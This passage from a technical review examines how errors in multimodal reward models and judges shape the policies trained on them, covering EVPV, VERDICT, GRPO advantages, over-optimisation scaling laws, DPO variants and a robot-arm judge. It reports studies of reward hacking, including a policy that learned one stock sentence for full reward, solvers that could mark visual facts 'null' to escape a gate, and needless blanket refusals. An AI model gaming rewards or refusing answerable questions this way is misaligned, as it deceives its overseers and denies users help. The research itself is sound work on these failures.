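These published averages don't quite match the individual benchmark results, but recalculating them doesn't change the ranking. EVPV-PRM was clearly better only with the largest solver. With the two smaller ones, it did worse than VisualPRM on MathVerse-VO, where the image contains the whole question.

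The gate can affect these choices, but it seems to add little. Wang and colleagues also ranked the solutions by the share of steps with a positive reward, which the gate can't change. With the 8B solver, this ranking reached 41.0% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for the full score.

The extracted facts matter more. Without them, EVPV-PRM's macro-F1 on VisualProcessBench fell from 67.5 to 62.1, about the same as VisualPRM's. Replacing the facts with a caption gave 63.4. Shuffling them so that they no longer described the right objects lowered macro-F1 to 59.8, below the score without any facts. The judge also needed the image, scoring only 54.9 when given the facts without it.

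Wang and colleagues also altered a growing share of the entries in the list while keeping everything else the same. Macro-F1 fell steadily for every judge they tested, although a few errors did little harm. This is good evidence that the verdicts depend on the extracted facts, but it doesn't show that they depend on the image itself. The judges followed the list closely enough for false entries to mislead them, much as BIRCH's judges follow a wrong anchor.

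False entries are fairly common. When people checked the lists for 534 problems, the image supported 82% of the entries. It supported 74% of the entries about relations, such as whether two lines are parallel.

### When the solver reports its own use of the image

EVPV relies on the solver to mark which steps need the image. If the solver writes "null" beside "there are four mugs", the gate doesn't apply and the step keeps its full reward. Wang and colleagues had people check 1,780 steps for this error. The solvers had left out the visual fact in 5.9% of the steps that needed one (10.6% for the 8B solver and 1.2% for the 38B solver).

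These solvers were only given instructions and were not rewarded for leaving out facts. Wang and colleagues argue that solvers have little incentive to omit facts because a separate verifier produces the base rewards. But a solver trained on the gated rewards would have an incentive, because with the numbers above, writing "null" would raise the reward for the false count from 0.005 to 0.8.

The solver could also keep the false claim and add true ones. If one claim in 20 is unsupported and the others score 0.95, the reliability is 0.48 and the gate is 0.44, compared with 0.007 for the solution with two claims. Having a separate model decide which steps need the image would prevent the first trick but not necessarily this one.

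The reliability score also applies to the whole solution. If the solver misreads one number, every step that relies on the image loses most of its reward, including steps that describe the image correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating reliability for each step instead.

### Three judges with separate viewpoints

*VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) uses three judges that score each reasoning step from 0 to 1 without seeing one another's scores. The visual judge considers whether the image supports the step, the logical judge whether it follows from earlier steps, and the contextual judge whether it stays on the question. The method doesn't write down any observations of the image, and none of the judges is trained for the task.

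As in the Nash-equilibrium method described earlier, disagreement counts against a step. VERDICT moves each judge's original score $\hat s_i$ towards the other judges' adjusted scores, whose mean is $\bar s^*_{-i}$:

$$s_i^*=\frac{\bar s^*_{-i}+\lambda_i\hat s_i}{1+\lambda_i}$$

A larger $\lambda_i$ keeps a judge closer to its original score. $\lambda_i$ is 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical one and 0.8 for the contextual one. The three equations have a single solution, which a program can calculate directly. VERDICT accepts a step if the adjusted scores have a mean above 0.6 and differ from that mean by less than 0.1 on average.

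Suppose a solver writes "there are four mugs", and the visual judge gives this step 0.3 while the other two give it 0.9. The adjusted scores are 0.48, 0.76 and 0.74. Their mean, 0.66, is high enough, but their average distance from the mean, 0.12, is too large, so VERDICT rejects the step. If all three judges had given 0.7, VERDICT would have accepted the step, even though the original scores would have had the same mean.

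At each point in a solution, the solver proposes three possible next steps. VERDICT continues with the accepted step that has the highest mean. If it accepts none, it takes the step with the best balance of high scores and agreement. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the solver, VERDICT raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 66.3% to 70.2%. Choosing the step with the highest plain average gave 68.7%, and choosing at random gave 66.9%.

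Disagreement is only a moderate sign that a step comes from a solution with a wrong final answer. On two benchmarks, Sinha and colleagues found that such a step had larger disagreement than a step from a solution with a right final answer about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On one of these benchmarks, accuracy was slightly higher without the rejection rule (60.3%) than with it (59.0%).

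The judges that provide the three viewpoints are also all copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different prompts, and so is the solver in the main experiments. Like a planner and verifier built from one model, they can all make the same misreading. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when all the judges are confidently wrong, but they haven't measured how often this happens.

### What each design costs and where a misreading can enter

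These studies use different tasks and measure cost differently, so the table can't rank the designs by efficiency.

| Design | Extra computation | Where a misreading can enter |
|---|---|---|
| MJ1 | A longer assessment, plus a partial second one for each output in training | The description of the image |
| Perceval | A check of every response | The check of each claim |
| EVPV | One extraction for each problem, plus the solver's list of visual facts | The extracted facts or the verifier's own reading |
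| VERDICT | 3.8 times the computing time of ordinary reasoning | The visual judge's score |

EVPV adds little computation when many solutions are being compared. For eight solutions of six steps each, a verifier that scores every step separately needs 48 calls, and EVPV adds one for the extractor. VERDICT needs three proposed steps and nine scores at each point in a solution. Most of its computation goes into writing the extra steps, because each score takes only one to five tokens. Sinha and colleagues estimate that running the judges in parallel would reduce the total to about 1.6 times the ordinary computing time.

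EVPV's extractor is the only component that reads the image without seeing an answer or a solution. It therefore can't copy a wrong count of the mugs from the text it helps check, though it can still miscount them itself. In MJ1, Perceval and VERDICT, the model that examines the image has already read the claim, so it can make the anchoring errors that Park and colleagues measured.

This independence also causes the extractor to miss some relevant facts. In the human check, its lists contained 92% of the visual facts that mattered for the solution. If a solution correctly states five such facts and omissions are independent, there is about a one in three chance that the list lacks at least one. EVPV gives a missing fact the same support score as a false one. A single score of zero among five claims closes the gate almost completely, so a correct solution can lose nearly all of its reward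 for the steps that rely on the image.

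## How does a judge's error change the model trained on it?

In GRPO, only the differences among the scores for one prompt affect the policy. Suppose the policy writes four answers about the photograph of the mugs, two of which are "Three mugs." and two the longer description that counts four. A lazy judge gives each short answer 0.6 and each long one 0.8. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the correct answers have an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones +1.

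The update then makes the wrong answers more likely. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so the policy becomes more likely to write "four" as well as "ceramic" and "steam", even if only the description raised the judge's score.

If the judge gives 0.69 and 0.71 instead, the mean is still 0.7 but the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. A judge that scores wrong answers slightly higher therefore changes the policy as much as one that scores them much higher. The advantages also depend on how rare the higher-scoring answer is. If only one answer in eight contains the wrong description, its advantage is +2.65, while each of the other seven has −0.38.

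### Errors that cancel, average out or accumulate

Some errors have no effect. If the judge adds 0.1 to all four scores for this photograph, the mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. Doubling every score doesn't change the advantages either, because the standard deviation doubles too. GRPO can therefore use a reward model whose scores aren't comparable across prompts.

Random errors favour the correct answer in one group and the wrong one in another, so they mostly average out over many updates, but they still slow training down. Suppose a perfect judge's scores would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the real judge adds independent noise of the same size. The total standard deviation is then about 0.14, so the real differences count for only about 70% of what they would without noise. If all four answers are equally good, the advantages consist entirely of noise. Errors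 average out only if they vary from one scoring to the next. If a reward model always gives the same answer the same wrong score, the policy can learn from that error.

A judge that consistently favors ungrounded detail pushes the policy toward it in every group where the answers differ in detail. As the policy's answers become more detailed, an answer needs still more detail to stand out. Two judges with the same benchmark accuracy can therefore affect the policy very differently if one makes mistakes at random and the other makes them whenever the wrong answer is more detailed.

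### Which errors harm the policy?

A preference for detail doesn't have to lead to wrong counts, because the policy could learn to write detailed answers that are also correct. Whether it does depends partly on what it writes at the start. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this mathematically for a simplified policy with a single prompt. In their simplest case, each answer $y$ has its own adjustable number $z_y$, and a higher $z_y$ makes the answer more likely. Training changes it at the rate

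$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to a detailed answer with the right count, but the policy rarely writes one. The average reward is then 0.686:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Three mugs." | 0.58 | 0.6 | −0.086 | −0.050 |
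| Detailed, four mugs | 0.40 | 0.8 | +0.114 | +0.046 |
| Detailed, three mugs | 0.02 | 0.9 | +0.214 | +0.004 |

The detailed correct answer has the highest reward, but $z_y$ grows about eleven times as fast for the detailed wrong answer as for the detailed correct one, because the policy writes the wrong one 20 times as often. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would change all three rates by the same factor. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on such an answer for arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough.

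Their analysis leads to five classes of error:

| Error | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets a higher reward than the best answer | Harmful, because the policy can settle on the bad answer |
| A bad answer gets a middling reward, and the policy writes it more often than the best answer | Harmful, because it can slow learning |
| An answer gets a wrong reward that is below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best answer |
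| An answer the policy almost never writes gets a wrong reward | Usually harmless |
| A mediocre answer gets a low reward, and the policy writes it more often than the best answer | Can help, by keeping the policy from settling on it |

The guarantee for rare answers weakens with longer training. The longer the model trains, the exponentially smaller the answer's starting probability must be to keep the effect of the error equally small.

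The last class of error, scoring too strictly, may sometimes train a model better than accurate scoring would. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter text model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following either could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. Partial rewards sometimes worked where strict ones failed, though. For the mug photograph, a judge might score "three mugs, with steam rising from one" as low as an answer with the wrong count. That score is too low for an answer whose only mistake is the steam, but it could keep the model from settling on answers with invented steam.

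This dependence on the policy helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts training results poorly. Shang and colleagues trained four small text models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model to measure the improvement. They adjusted accuracy to ignore mistakes in which the rejected answers scored below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

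### Over-optimisation

A judge that is mostly right about the policy's first answers can still be wrong about the answers the policy learns to write. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this with text models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with six billion parameters as the oracle, the stronger evaluation that stands in for true quality. The oracle labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a policy against a smaller model, the oracle's score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

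This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that bypass the image as another form of reward hacking.

Gao and colleagues describe the rise and fall using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the oracle's score relative to the start is approximately

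$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

for reinforcement learning and for choosing the best of $N$ answers, respectively. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The second curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the whole gain has disappeared.

Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the reward is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed, and the noise has mean zero. The expected quality of an answer with reward $s$ is

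$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\,\big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in reward is a gain in quality. Quality therefore rises more slowly than the reward, but it doesn't fall. When quality does fall, Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better within the range of lengths in that data, but not beyond it. Similarly, a judge may learn from its training pairs that a description with five details is usually better than one with two. It may then give an even higher score to a description with thirty details, most of them invented.

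Larger reward models and more preference data reduced over-optimisation. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't over-optimise more. A KL divergence penalty, a common safeguard, worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the oracle's score at any given distance, although this may depend on the training settings.

More recent work relates the possible gain to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper bound for a simplified model in which the true qualities of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$:

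$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the bound. More data raises it only slowly. With $p=1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the data limit by about 38%.

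Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter text model. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, although $\log M$ itself fit almost as well for the smallest reward model. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. But their model assumes the labels have no consistent bias. If annotators or a labelling model favour ungrounded detail, more labels of the same kind would teach the reward model that preference more reliably.

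### Choosing the best of N answers

Selection can exploit a judge's errors without any training. In best-of-$N$ selection, the policy writes $N$ answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original policy, in the form that Gao and colleagues use, is

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is about 1.2 for eight answers and 3.2 for 64.

Suppose 10% of the policy's answers are detailed descriptions with the wrong count, and the judge always scores them above "Three mugs." If all the other answers are short and correct, the chance of selecting a wrong answer is $1-0.9^N$. If another 10% are detailed and correct, and the judge scores those highest, the chance is $0.9^N-0.8^N$. The table gives both chances as percentages.

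| Answers to choose from | No detailed correct answers | 10% detailed and correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 24.7 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 26.3 |
| 16 | 81.5 | 15.7 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

When a judge chooses among many answers, the result depends almost entirely on which kind of answer it ranks highest. If that kind is wrong, generating more answers makes the selection worse. Something similar happened in the shortcut experiments described earlier, where using one ordinary reward model to pick among 64 answers lowered the MM-Vet score.

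Developers may also use the selected answers as training data, which passes the judge's preference on to the next model.

### Learning from preferences without a separate reward model

In direct preference optimization (DPO), a judge that labels the training pairs can pass on its errors. DPO can also teach a policy to ignore the image when every label is right. It treats the policy itself as a reward model. For an image $m$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$, the implicit reward is

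$$r(m,q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}+\beta\log Z(m,q)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before training, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from that copy. The term $Z(m,q)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when DPO compares their rewards.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, divide the policy's preference for the better answer, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$, into two parts:

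$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,q)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid q)}}_{\text{from the text}}+\underbrace{\Delta_m}_{\text{added by the image}}$$

DPO rewards an increase in the total, whichever part produces it. With the mug pair, the policy could learn to prefer short answers, whatever the photograph shows.

In their *mDPO* experiments of 2024, Wang and colleagues found that DPO worked about as well without the images, and they added the image comparisons described earlier. For an original image $m_w$ and a cropped one $m_l$, the loss is

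$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)}\right)$$

The loss falls when the answer's probability, relative to the fixed copy's, is higher with the original image than with the cropped one. The table shows how these comparisons and the anchor term, which keeps preferred answers probable, each affected the policy, Bunny. MMHalBench scores range from 0 to 6.

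| Training | MMHalBench score | Responses mentioning absent objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| mDPO without image comparisons | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| mDPO without the anchor term | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| mDPO with random images as the worse match | 2.81 | 40.7 |
| Full mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 |

The image comparisons contributed more than the anchor term, and the choice of the worse image also mattered. When that image was random, the model mentioned absent objects about as often as it did without any image comparisons, although its MMHalBench score was higher. From such pairs, a policy can learn that an answer about mugs doesn't fit a picture of a street without learning to count mugs.

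Later work criticises both the objective and the images. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, point out that $Z$ no longer cancels when the two images differ. The loss above leaves out the term

$$\beta\log\frac{Z(m_w,q)}{Z(m_l,q)}$$

which shifts the comparison by a different, unknown amount for each example. Their method puts both images in the same prompt and tells the policy which one to answer about. It can then compare two answers to the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels again.

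Deng and colleagues also edit a single detail in each image so that the policy can't use style or background to tell the pair apart. For the mugs, this could mean adding a fourth one. Their method had the best overall results on five benchmarks. The edited images also improved several other training methods, so at least part of the benefit comes from better comparisons rather than the corrected objective.

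Feng and colleagues found that ordinary DPO did not solve the problem in LLaVA-1.5. Both before and after DPO, the model's internal representations of original images largely overlapped with those of images with key content removed. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise argues that preferences between answers can't guarantee that the model reads the image accurately.

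DPO doesn't avoid over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the oracle. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

### What happens when a reward model responds to fluency?

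In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the scores of process reward models. They used GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

With a reward model from the Skywork family, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a reward model from the Qwen family, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This earned full reward because the Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, and the sentence contains no mistake.

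To see what the Skywork model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't mean the solutions were correct, because training had hardly improved accuracy on the original problems.

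Testing the reward model before training might not have revealed the weakness. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions, a larger Skywork model's scores changed by only 0.02 on average. Its larger size may partly explain the contrast, but a model can also learn during training to use wording that ordinary solutions rarely contain. The larger Skywork model also depended too little on the question. Removing the question lowered its scores by only 0.20 on average, and the Qwen model's by 0.07.

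Khanbayov and Kurban describe a judge that rewards fluent but visually ungrounded reasoning as the multimodal version of this problem. The error should spread in the same way, because GRPO uses the scores identically whether or not the judge saw an image. A rephrasing test could also carry over, with a trained policy's answers rewritten to remove details the image doesn't support, to measure how much the reward falls.

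Answers about images can also be empty. "There are some objects on a table" doesn't contradict the mug photograph, so a judge that checks only for false claims would find no fault with it. A judge that also checks whether the answer gives the number of mugs would reject it.

The size of the effect may differ for other policies. Tiwari and colleagues trained one small policy on problems it could rarely solve, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. A policy that usually counts three mugs correctly starts with many correct answers, so the same bias in a judge might do less damage.

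## What happened when models were trained on flawed visual rewards?

Most measurements of how a flawed visual reward affects a policy use rewards that a program computes by fixed rules, not written verdicts. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, mainly on deciding whether to answer or refuse a question about an image. For example, a good model answers a question about mugs on a table and refuses to help make a weapon.

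Each model first learned to imitate 2,439 example responses. It then trained with GRPO on 649 questions, 415 of them harmless and 234 risky. Yao and colleagues compared three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and checks whether the decision to refuse fits a label that marks the question as harmless or risky. It doesn't use the image or a reference answer.
- The answer-aware reward also gives points for words that the response shares with a reference answer.
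- The evidence-aware reward also gives points for naming things in the image, and subtracts points for words found neither in the reference answer nor in a list of what the image shows.

The main part of the outcome-only reward is:

| Question | Response refuses | Response answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

All three rewards also subtract 0.01 points per word and add 0.1 points if a response has more than five words. With the outcome-only reward, "Three mugs." earns 1.48 points and "There are four mugs on the table." earns 1.53.

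The outcome-only reward also encourages needless refusals. The policy doesn't receive the label, so it has to guess. If $p$ is the probability that a question is risky, refusing instead of answering changes the expected reward by

$$6p-3(1-p)=9p-3$$

so refusing pays whenever $p$ is above one third. A 100-word answer also costs 0.9 points more than a ten-word refusal, which lowers the threshold to 23%. Since 36% of the training questions are risky, a policy that couldn't tell them apart would earn more by refusing everything.

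### Measuring the damage

The oracle was Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger MLLM. It received the image, the question, the label and a reference response, and decided whether the policy's response was hacking. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of responses $y_{\text{RL}}$ that it labelled this way after reinforcement learning:

$$\text{RHR}=\Pr\big[y_{\text{RL}}\text{ is hacking}\big]$$

The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) covers only the questions on which the response earns a higher training reward $r$ than the response before reinforcement learning, $y_{\text{SFT}}$:

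$$\text{NRFR}=\Pr\big[y_{\text{RL}}\text{ is hacking}\;\big|\;r(y_{\text{RL}})>r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big]$$

An NRFR above the RHR means that hacking responses are more common where the reward rose than elsewhere. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are hacking, and the reward rose on 60 questions, 30 of which have hacking responses. The RHR is 40% and the NRFR is 50%. Among the other 40 questions, 10 have hacking responses, or 25%.

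Yao and colleagues found this for the 2B and 32B models with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates failures. The NRFR alone doesn't show that, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier response was also hacking the reward. For example, if a policy cut a needless refusal from 30 words to 10, its reward would rise by 0.2 and the response would count as a newly rewarded failure, even though the policy had refused before.

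Better evidence comes from a direct comparison, in which the oracle used a 0-to-10 scale to score responses from before and after reinforcement learning. With the outcome-only reward, the average score fell by 0.98 for the 2B model and 0.64 for the 32B model, while the training reward rose. The table shows the results on 320 test questions as percentages.

| Measure | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
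| Hacking rate, outcome-only reward | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Hacking rate, answer-aware reward | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Hacking rate, evidence-aware reward | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Responses worse than before, answer-aware reward | 40.0 | 35.3 | 41.7 | 26.4 |

Larger models hacked less, but even at 32B, 54.9% of responses were worse after reinforcement learning with the outcome-only reward. With the answer-aware reward, the average score rose slightly at every size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points. Yao and colleagues stress that many individual responses still got worse, but some would score lower by chance even if training had changed nothing. The oracle's prompt also identified which response came from the trained model and always listed it second, which could have shifted the scores.

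The answer-aware reward probably helped mainly through the reference answers. A response that contains a quarter of the reference's words gains 1.5 points, more than the 1.25 points that depend on whether it answers a harmless question. A standard refusal shares few words with a normal answer, so it misses most of this gain. But the oracle also compared responses with a reference, which may have made the answer-aware policies look somewhat better than they were.

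Hacking was more common when Yao and colleagues added ambiguous questions to both the training and the test data. For the 2B model, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% with the answer-aware reward. They attribute the increase to the rewards rather than to harder questions. This explanation fits the outcome-only reward, which gives 1.5 points more for refusing an ambiguous question. But the answer-aware reward favours answering such questions, and the rate rose by nearly as much. Harder test questions may therefore explain part of the increase.

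### Three kinds of hacking

Yao and colleagues divide the failures into three kinds, which can occur together:

- Decision hacking is choosing to answer or refuse because of the reward, whatever the image shows. A policy might refuse to count the mugs because refusals earn more on average when it is unsure.
- Evidence hacking is citing visual evidence without relying on it. In one example, a policy gave the right answer to a question about a chart but invented the evidence for it. A refusal that merely adds "The image contains knives" is another example.
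- Reward-form hacking is repeating a form of words that earns a high reward. A policy might answer every question with "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request."

To provoke the last kind, they gave 5 points for exactly that sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a further penalty for long responses. They used this reward to compare three training algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO. RLOO subtracts from each response's reward the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with a different clipping rule.

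| Algorithm | Hacking rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 2B to 8B | 48 to 53 |
| RLOO, 2B to 8B | 67 to 68 |
| DAPO, 2B | 67.2 |
| DAPO, 4B | 48.5 |
| DAPO, 8B | 45.5 |

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO weakens extreme rewards. If one response in eight earns 5 points and the rest earn −1, the high-scoring response has an advantage of 6 with RLOO and 2.65 with GRPO. They recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But refusing everything maximizes this reward, and GRPO raised the reward most slowly. Its hacking rate may be lower only because the model had learned less by the end of training, and longer training could remove the difference.

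A milder experiment used charts and rewarded only the format of the response. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in models that locate objects by drawing boxes. Some learned to draw a box around the whole image or a single pixel because the scoring rule counted either as a hit. The survey attributes such failures largely to rewards that check only the final output.

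### Does checking visual evidence help?

Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence improves a reward only if the verifier is reliable. On the safety questions, the evidence-aware reward used a list of things in each image, with 19 entries on average. If $C$ is the set of content words in the response and $E$ is the list, the points for evidence are

$$e=1.5\sqrt{\frac{|C\cap E|}{|E|}}$$

This formula ignores how the words fit together, so "a blue mug beside a red kettle" gets the same score as "a red mug beside a blue kettle". The penalty for unsupported words, on the other hand, can be too strict. A response that correctly mentions a "cup" loses points if the list and the reference answer contain only "mug".

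Adding these keyword checks raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 25.5% to 27.7%, a difference of seven responses out of 320. That difference could be due to chance, but the rate also rose by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points at the other three model sizes. Yao and colleagues suspect that policies earned reward by naming objects. They didn't test the two parts of the evidence reward separately, so the penalty on correct words may also have contributed.

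On chart questions, they replaced the keyword checks with Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged whether each response was grounded. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward to 8.5%. Both the verifier and the task differed between the two comparisons, although they say only the verifier did. To separate the effects, they would need to test both verifiers on both tasks.

Qwen3-VL-235B checked the evidence during training and was also the oracle. A policy could learn to write what Qwen3-VL-235B accepts, and the oracle would then find less hacking. If Qwen3-VL-235B misread a chart, it could reward the wrong reading in training and approve it again in the test. The oracle was kept out of training only for the safety questions, although the paper's appendix says it never took part in training.

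The hacking rate on the safety questions is also weak evidence about perception. The oracle's instructions define hacking as needless or standard refusals, generic answers and responses that put looking safe ahead of being right. The definition doesn't mention false statements about the image, so a response that miscounts the mugs on a table might not qualify as hacking. Grounding does affect the scores from 0 to 10, but only as one of five criteria.

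*Staying VIGILant* (2026) measures hallucination more directly, again with a rule-based reward. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, rewarding correct answers on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in an image. The resulting model was competitive on mathematical questions with images but did worse on hallucination benchmarks than a model trained with the paper's own method. This shows only that the paper's method reduced hallucination more, not that the POPE reward increased it.

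### A robot that collected rewards without finishing its task

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used an MLLM to judge whether a simulated robot arm had picked up a nut and placed it on a peg. At every step, Qwen3-VL-8B received a few frames of the video so far and output "1" for complete or "0" for incomplete, without explanation. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

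The judge often rewarded the robot too early, for instance when it had only picked up the nut. Gumbsch and colleagues tested the judge on clips from three successful demonstrations and found that it rewarded 5.3% of the clips in which the nut wasn't yet on the peg and only 0.6% of those in which it was.

The judge was right about nearly 95% of unfinished attempts, but it was almost nine times as likely to reward an unfinished attempt as a finished one. The robot could learn to repeat whatever triggered the false rewards. In another task, moving a can, the judge recognised every completed clip but also rewarded 26.1% of the unfinished ones.

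Gumbsch and colleagues tested whether better verdicts would help by having a second MLLM rewrite the judge's instructions using the demonstrations. Under the new instructions for the nut task, the judge must check whether the nut is "fully seated on top of the peg". The table shows the percentage of clips that the judge rewarded before and after the change.

| Task | Unfinished clips rewarded | Finished clips rewarded |
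|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg | 5.3 → 0 | 0.6 → 14.9 |
| Moving a can | 26.1 → 0 | 100 → 68.8 |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0 → 0 | 0 → 41.3 |

They then trained new policies with one reward at the end of each attempt. Across the simulated tasks, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40%. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate was about 20% higher after roughly 100 attempts, matching a robot trained with a hand-written success test.

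Because only the instructions changed, this is good evidence that the judge's errors had held the robots back. False rewards weren't the only cause. In the stick task, the original judge gave no rewards on the demonstrations, so the policy probably had too few successes to learn from. In the can task, the new instructions made the judge miss nearly a third of the finished clips, but the policy still learned better. This suggests that in the can task, false rewards did more harm than missed successes.

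Instructions can improve a judge's verdicts even when they describe the scene inaccurately. The best instructions for the stick task call the stick red, although it is blue. Gumbsch and colleagues think the wrong colour helps because it matches what the judge perceives.

### Policies trained on generative judges

None of Yao and colleagues' main experiments uses a generative judge as the reward. Their chart verifier is a generative judge, but it supplies only part of the reward, and the robot's judge writes a single digit. There is much less evidence from judges that assess a policy's written answers. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) reports no earlier systematic study of how hallucination affects the training of reasoning MLLMs with any kind of reward.

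Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Generative RLHF-V*, come closest to the full process. Their judge reads two answers, writes criteria and an analysis, and scores both. They trained it with reinforcement learning on preference pairs and then used it to train policies with GRPO. For each prompt, the policy writes $k$ answers, normally five, and the judge compares them in pairs. The reward for answer $y_i$ is its average score:

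$$S(y_i)=\frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{j\neq i}\big[s(y_i\mid y_i,y_j)+s(y_i\mid y_j,y_i)\big]$$

The two terms are the scores a response receives when it is shown first and when it is shown second, so combining them cancels out a preference for one position but not a preference for detail.

Policies trained this way improved by 18.1% on average across four models and seven benchmarks, compared with 5.3% for ordinary training on a scalar reward model. The table shows three of the benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-Bench scores open-ended answers against reference answers, so scores can exceed 100. MM-Vet v2 is a newer version of MM-Vet, a test of visual skills.

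| Source of the reward | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | MM-Vet v2 |
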